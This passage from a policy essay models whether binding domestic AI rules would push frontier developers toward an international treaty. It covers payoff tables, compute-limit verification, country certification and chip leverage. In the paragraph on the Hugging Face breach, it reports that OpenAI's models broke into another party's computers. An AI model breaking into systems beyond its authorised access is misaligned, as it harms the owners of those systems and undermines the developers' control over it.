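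The desire for a level playing field explains Anthropic's record even less well. Anthropic helped to pass the state laws that now bind it, then asked for a stricter federal one. A firm that cared only about equal terms would have resisted the rules at home, or at least asked for China to adopt them. Anthropic instead wants to keep chips from Chinese developers. It writes that if the United States and its allies act now, "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" (Anthropic). That would be much bigger than the present lead, since Anthropic also writes that Chinese developers trail closely.

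Anthropic justifies the lead on security grounds and says it would also help talks with Chinese experts about AI safety. Amodei argues that autocracies could use powerful AI for permanent repression, which is a reason to want them behind rather than level. The same policy would protect Anthropic's sales. But Amodei is also willing to let the government block Anthropic's own models. This is some evidence that he believes what he says about the danger, because a company that wanted only to weaken its Chinese rivals could ask for export controls alone.

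Of the 2026 proposals, Hassabis's market-access test is the closest to what a firm bound by domestic rules would ask for, since American and foreign models would face the same examination. But no binding federal rule of this kind put Google at a disadvantage when he proposed it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) covers the plan alongside Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 the same week. The release may have made the clause about foreign models look more urgent, but Hassabis had already written it.

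According to Altman, the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its own model training in July. No rule required the pause. It may be a sign of sincere concern, but a company whose models have just broken into someone else's computers also has legal and commercial reasons to stop and find out why.

In September, the legislators who had sponsored the three state laws called on all frontier developers to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves immediately, with outside verification, rather than wait for governments (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). American companies could begin such an agreement without China, although they might need assurance that it wouldn't break antitrust law. Each would then slow down alongside its closest competitors, while Moonshot and DeepSeek would remain free to catch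 up.

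## Whether binding domestic rules would make AI firms back a treaty

No American statute yet requires a frontier AI company to delay a launch or limit its training, so any account of how companies would respond to one is a prediction. The payoff model from the bribery case predicts different company responses to a duty to publish safety plans, a government review before each launch, and a limit on training or on AI systems that do AI research.

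### What each rule would cost

As before, the firm earns 50 when no country has the rule, *p* is the chance that a repeal campaign succeeds, and *q* is the chance that an extension campaign succeeds. The earnings are again invented.

| Rule | Earnings if only the home country has it | Earnings if every country has it | Gain from repeal campaign | Gain from extension campaign | Extension is better when |
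|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 49 | 49.5 | *p* | 0.5*q* | *q* > 2*p* |
| One-month review | 39 | 49 | 11*p* | 10*q* | *q* > 1.1*p* |
| Limit on training | 10 | 40 | 40*p* | 30*q* | *q* > 1.33*p* |

Disclosure takes up staff time but drives few customers away. If a campaign costs 2, neither campaign is worth running, even if it is certain to succeed. Companies should therefore put up with disclosure and argue over details, such as whether one federal law should replace several state ones. A company that fears giving away secrets would resist harder, as the oil companies did, and would still have that fear if other countries copied the rule.

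For the review, suppose the firm earns 20 from ordinary business and 10 for each month that its newest model is ahead of foreign ones. With a three-month lead, it earns 50. If foreign rivals keep to their own schedules, a one-month review costs the firm 10 in lost lead, plus 1 for the review itself. If the rivals also had to wait a month, the firm would get the 10 back. This is close to the basic case, so the firm should campaign for extension once repeal looks unlikely.

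The loss could be larger if limits on staff access also delay work on the next model. The second model would then be two months late and the third three months late, and by then the lead would be gone.

The lead lost under binding domestic rules could also be smaller. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country that stops while a follower six months behind continues. The follower needs 12 months to catch up, because 81 percent of its initial progress comes from the leader's discoveries and it has less left to learn from them as it draws closer. On average, the leader loses only half a month of its lead for each month it stands still. But the six- and 12-month figures come from a scenario, not from data on Chinese developers, and a rival that did more of its own research would catch up sooner.

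A limit on training would hurt the firm far more, because it would have to keep selling an ageing model while foreign rivals overtook it. How much of that loss a worldwide limit would reverse depends on its form. A ceiling lets companies below it keep improving until they reach it, so the leader loses its lead even if everyone complies. A freeze would hold every company at its current level and save the money they spend racing each other. The leader might then earn 55, which is more than it would earn with no rule, as was true of the efficient firm in the bribery example. Chinese developers would presumably insist on a ceiling.

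A firm under such a limit has so much at stake that it should campaign for a treaty even when one is unlikely. A campaign that costs 2 is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 7 percent, compared with 20 percent for the review.

Amodei's latest statement fits this. On 6 December he wrote that the American industry should not pause AI development unless China does too, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He called the chance of China joining "very low" and added, "but we should try". The request may still be sincere, since under the model, a firm should make it even when the odds are poor. But no law requires Anthropic to pause, so Amodei was also arguing against a unilateral rule before anyone had imposed it, as DuPont did in 1987.

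### The case for expecting support

Only a few companies build frontier models. The CFC industry was similarly concentrated, and GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* counts the small number of producers among the favourable circumstances. Concentration also eases the free-rider problem. In the earlier example, ten firms each gained 3.6 from a campaign that cost 12. If three firms shared the same total gain, each would get 12 and could pay for the campaign alone without losing money.

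However, the most important CFC producers were in allied countries, while the leading AI developers are in two rival powers. Ferguson (2026) described two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and in June saw little sign of an arms control agreement. The number of companies may also grow, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability.

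Foreign rivals are close behind, so even a short delay could use up much of a firm's lead. A one-month review would take a twelfth of a one-year lead but a third of a three-month one. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months by 2025. Yet close rivals also make a treaty harder to enforce. Gan calculates that a follower with as much computing power as the leader could make up a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12, leaving the leader less time to respond to cheating.

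A strict limit would also be extremely costly for one country's companies to bear alone. But companies would fight hardest to stop such a law, since stopping it is worth 40 to each of them. Congress would probably pass one only after a disaster, as it passed the FCPA only after Watergate. A disaster might also make the law hard to repeal, and companies would then have their strongest reason to want it extended to foreign competitors.

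### The case for expecting requests for relief

AI firms may find it easier to get domestic rules loosened than to get a treaty. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, though it never became law. The current US review scheme is voluntary, so officials can relax it without a vote. The European Union has already postponed some of its rules.

The companies' recent behaviour is some evidence that they are not simply seeking relief. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed within days. But Huamani and Chan note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that the proposals depend on mutual action and to some extent on regulation, and that President Trump pushed back. Martin thinks the industry's competing incentives could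 make a slowdown unlikely (*Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*).

AI firms can cite rivalry with China as a reason to relax domestic rules. Exporters seeking relief in 1981 had a weaker argument, because losing a power-station contract did not threaten national security. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that governments gain little by giving up oversight, because AI leads disappear within months and well-designed rules need not slow companies down. This argument is less persuasive for companies, which can earn a lot in a few months.

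Gan's results give the companies' argument some support. In his scenario, some domestic rules reduce the leader's own risk of catastrophe but raise the risk for the world, because they slow the leader late in the race and let the follower catch up when both have very powerful systems. Other rules spread the delay more evenly. A company could cite this work against a monthly cap on risk, for example, but not against every domestic rule.

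A federal law may also put most of the important competitors on equal terms without a treaty. If it delays OpenAI, Anthropic and Google equally, each loses only the customers who would switch to a Chinese model. Some banks and government agencies presumably never would. If the review cost a firm 3 in lost business instead of 10, a guaranteed treaty would be worth only 3 to it, barely more than the cost of the campaign. But Chinese companies sell capable models cheaply, and many businesses are more willing than banks to use them.

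Companies could instead develop or host their models in a country without the rule. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects governments to weigh this risk against the risk of splitting the market into incompatible regimes. Hosting is easier to move than training because running a finished model takes much less computing power. Frontier training needs enormous data centres, and the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to a UN panel's report that Tanner and colleagues summarise. Congress could also write a law that applies to American companies abroad, as the FCPA does, but it wouldn't cover a new company that foreigners founded elsewhere.

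Finally, AI companies have no obvious counterpart to the CFC substitutes. Ans Kolk, a management professor, argues in the University of Amsterdam's *Lessons from Montreal for today's PFAS issues* (2026) that negotiators must distinguish companies heavily invested in an old technology from those able to switch. A limit on training would hurt a chip maker such as Nvidia, which has nothing to sell in place of the chips that developers would no longer need.

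The bribery case suggests that a substitute isn't essential, since exporters had none and still backed a treaty. AI companies might have a partial one, because computers that train models can serve customers instead. Gan assumes that a company going at full speed puts half its computing power into improving its models. A worldwide limit would free much of that half for selling the models it already has. But customers might not buy that much more of an ageing product, and competition would push the price down as others caught up.

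### Why firms make verification a condition

A company gains little from a treaty that its rivals can secretly break, and it could lose, because a treaty makes the domestic rule harder to repeal. Without a treaty, the firm that earns 10 under a domestic limit on training expects 10 + 40*p*, where *p* is the chance of repeal. If a treaty rules out repeal and foreign rivals comply with probability *e*, the firm expects 10 + 30*e*, so it should back the treaty only if *e* is more than 1.33*p*. If it gives repeal a 30 percent chance, it needs more than a 40 percent chance that its rivals will comply.

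Anthropic asks for something like this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that the company thinks a pause would work only if several leading developers in more than one country all halted on equal terms and could check on one another. Amodei again asked for a verifiable freeze in a statement on 6 December, according to Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026). According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, this implies that both the United States and China would have to take part.

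Any company that wanted the treaty to work would set this condition, but it would also suit a company that wanted no treaty, because nobody can meet it yet. A company is more likely to want the treaty to work if it helps develop ways to verify compliance, for instance by letting outsiders test monitoring equipment in its data centres.

### What inspectors could find

Most proposals rely on counting chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals and examines how small a data centre could be before inspectors would miss it. Satellites reliably find a site with computing power equivalent to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant. A site with the equivalent of 1,000 can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit inside a shipping container.

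Four of the eight proposals would forbid training that uses more than a fixed number of computing operations, with limits between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷. If each H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, we can easily calculate how many H100s a violator would need to exceed a limit in a given time.

| Training forbidden above | H100s needed to break the limit in a month | Chance of finding the site |
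|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | about 1,000 | Low |
| 10²⁵ operations | about 10,000 | Good, unless the owner hides it |
| 10²⁷ operations | about 1 million | High |

Someone willing to wait longer would need fewer chips. Hiding a site also helps, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think a closer search would leave around a million unaccounted for, which would limit any hidden cluster to roughly that number.

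A high limit is therefore much easier to enforce than a low one. But as algorithms improve, a dangerous model takes less computing power to train, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit until it fell below what inspectors can detect.

New chips are easier to track than old ones. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory those processors need, and only ASML makes the EUV machines used to produce them. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to an approved data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, but they leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement or respond to a violation.

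A limit on AI research would be the hardest to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of those advances took fewer than eight H100s to develop, which Scher calls "effectively undetectable". But researchers need larger experiments to learn which ideas work at full scale, and those experiments are easier to detect.

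Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance, some of them not ready for use. Many depend on people instead of machines. Perhaps tens of thousands of people could advance frontier AI, so inspectors could interview many of them. Governments could also reward informants, much as the SEC pays people who report securities violations 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says whistleblowers could still be effective if developers split their work among many small sites.

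Automated research would weaken some of these methods. A treaty shouldn't count on an AI system to turn against a secret project and seek asylum, as a human researcher might. Anyone can also copy an AI system. But inspectors could monitor AI systems much more closely than the law would let them monitor employees. Scher suggests using AI to read a company's code and report only violations, which would let inspectors check a developer without learning its trade secrets.

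A pre-release review is much easier to verify than a limit on training or research, because nobody can sell a model to the public in secret. Foreign governments could still approve their own companies' models without really examining them, and a company could use an unreleased model for its own research. But a treaty on reviews would give bound firms equal launch delays, which is most of what they want, with little need for spying. Firms bound by a limit on training or research would have more to gain from a treaty, but they would find it harder to tell whether foreign competitors were complying.

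Gan adds that verification gets harder the longer a pause lasts. Companies keep installing chips during a pause, so a country that cheats later can catch up faster, and the others have less time to notice and restart. In his example, each country needs about seven months to respond. The trailing country would need 12 months to catch up with the leader if it cheated at the start of the pause, but less than six if it cheated after two years. The agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months. Halving those costs extends that period to nearly 32 months, and doubling them makes an agreement impossible from the start. The exact months mean little because Gan assumed the inputs, but the example gives companies reason to doubt that a signed pause would stay safe permanently.

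A right to withdraw would reassure companies that fear being trapped in a treaty, but withdrawal has to be quick. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons perhaps the closest precedent. START let either country leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. A country that had to wait that long before restarting AI development would have only six of Gan's 12 months left, fewer than the seven he says it needs.

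### Certifying countries

An alternative to a worldwide pause is to make safety rules a condition of trade. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies, checking whether each country had adopted minimum rules for frontier AI and could enforce them. Those rules might require licences for large training runs, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

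Members would enforce the standard through trade, by refusing products whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries and withholding chips and other inputs from those countries. To keep its certificate, each member would have to write both restrictions into its own law. Governments normally have to agree to punish a violator, and each would rather leave the burden to others. Under this system, punishment would be automatic unless governments agreed to prevent it.

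Aviation works somewhat like this. A UN agency audits how well each country supervises its airlines, and if a country falls short, the United States can bar that country's airlines from flying there. Trager and colleagues also wanted national regulators to deal with the companies, so that foreign inspectors would have less chance to learn the companies' secrets. Two of the twelve people who wrote the proposal worked at Microsoft, though they did not speak for it.

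A bound firm should prefer this plan to a charge on imports at home, because its unbound rivals would lose access to every member's market. If the rivals' governments joined, the rivals would have to meet the same minimum standard. The plan also relies on a market worth having and a credible threat to close it, the two conditions DeSombre found important.

The plan would be much harder to enforce than the rule on turtles. Customs officers can check a shrimper's paperwork, but they can't tell which model helped to design a water pump. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, which never passes through customs. And the plan covers only civilian AI, so a government could keep developing a powerful system under military control.

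Trager and colleagues also admit that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or the spread of nuclear weapons. They suggest starting with a small group of countries if necessary. A strict version would be harder to launch and could unravel if a major market left.

Later work has adopted parts of the idea and explored other routes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites the plan and gives two reasons to prefer international agreements to purely domestic rules: chip supply chains and AI's harms both cross borders. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would combine national regulation with bodies modelled on those for nuclear energy and a US-led partnership of allies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) instead drafted an agreement to restrict large training runs and dangerous research,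 built around a coalition led by the United States and China. Starting with the two main rivals is harder, but it directly addresses the competition that American companies worry about.

### Chips as a threat and as payment

Threatening to withhold advanced chips is the strongest form of pressure available, because so few companies can make them. A country that wants to host data centres but can't make its own chips would have to take the threat seriously. Certification could therefore close off many of the places a company might move to, even if China refused to join.

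Threatening to cut off chips would work less well against China, because the United States already restricts sales of the best ones there. In the earlier model, a government adopted a rule when the trade it risked losing, *mc*, exceeded the 20 that adoption would cost its firms. China can't lose supplies it already doesn't get, so Washington would have to offer to restore some of them, as a payment *t*. If the restored supplies were worth 25 to Chinese developers, China would gain by accepting the rule.

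Giving China more chips would make cheating easier. In Gan's model, giving the follower as much computing power as the leader cuts its catch-up time from 12 months to 4.4, and deterring a secret advance then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Chips that went only to inspected data centres would be safer, but China might value them less. American developers would also be helping their closest foreign rivals get better hardware, which Amodei opposes. Some developers might prefer the existing handicap to a treaty on those terms.

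### A coalition without China

An agreement among democracies would still not bind the most important foreign rivals. Suppose all of the 10 that a firm loses through a one-month review goes to Chinese companies. If Europe and Japan adopted the same review for their own developers, the firm would recover none of it.

The firm would recover some of this loss if the coalition also kept unreviewed models out of its markets. If 6 of the 10 were lost in member countries, closing those markets could return the 6, as long as customers didn't download the models anyway. The firm would still lose the other 4 in countries such as Brazil, where Chinese models would arrive a month sooner relative to its own than before.

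Withholding chips from Chinese companies could lengthen the American lead, but it wouldn't make those companies follow the rule. If the lead grew from three months to six, a one-month review would use up a sixth of it instead of a third, so the rule would be less of a burden on American firms. If the rule limited training, though, a longer lead would only delay the point at which Chinese companies overtook the firms under the limit.

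So this kind of coalition gives American firms an advantage, or a cushion, more than a level playing field. It may still be a reasonable start. The Montreal Protocol's trade rule put more pressure on outsiders as membership grew, and a coalition that offered China membership on equal terms could try to do the same.

A rival group would weaken that pressure, and one has begun to form. By this summer, 24 countries and other parties, including the European Union, had signed up to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, according to Tanner and colleagues. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and wants to base in Shanghai. Neither group has adopted a binding safety rule for frontier AI. This fits Lancieri's prediction that countries with similar interests will try to harmonise their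 rules while larger differences push them apart.

### Treaties as a reason to wait

A company that says it will accept a rule once China does may stay free of that rule for a long time, and if *q* is small enough, its position is close to a refusal. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that experts expected no deal when the two presidents met, despite requests from OpenAI and Anthropic.

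The Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) made a harsher accusation, that American companies wanted to maintain "market dominance". It noted that they were calling for a slowdown while still adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, which has its own reasons to discredit a slowdown. The observation is still relevant, but a company that sincerely wanted everyone to stop would do the same things if it expected others to continue.

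The companies' position on domestic law during treaty talks is more informative. An AI company that asked Congress to postpone mandatory testing until China agreed to the same tests would have a reason to hope the talks failed, as did the lobbyists who wanted the bribery ban suspended if no treaty was reached.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for AI legislation and listed steps that Anthropic was already taking towards them. Amodei has also supported letting the American government block unsafe models without waiting for China. He wants only a pause to be conditional on China. The payoff model predicts the same division, since a firm can bear a review alone at moderate cost but could lose most of its business under a unilateral halt.

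Congress could reduce companies' incentive to stall treaty talks by first passing a domestic rule and keeping it in force whatever happened in the talks. It could also make part of the law conditional on foreign agreement, for example by requiring a one-month review immediately but limiting training only after China and other major developers had accepted a verified limit. Companies would then have no reason to want talks on the review to fail. They would still have a financial reason to want talks on the training limit to collapse, unless they expected to gain from a freeze or feared that Congress would eventually impose the limit anyway.
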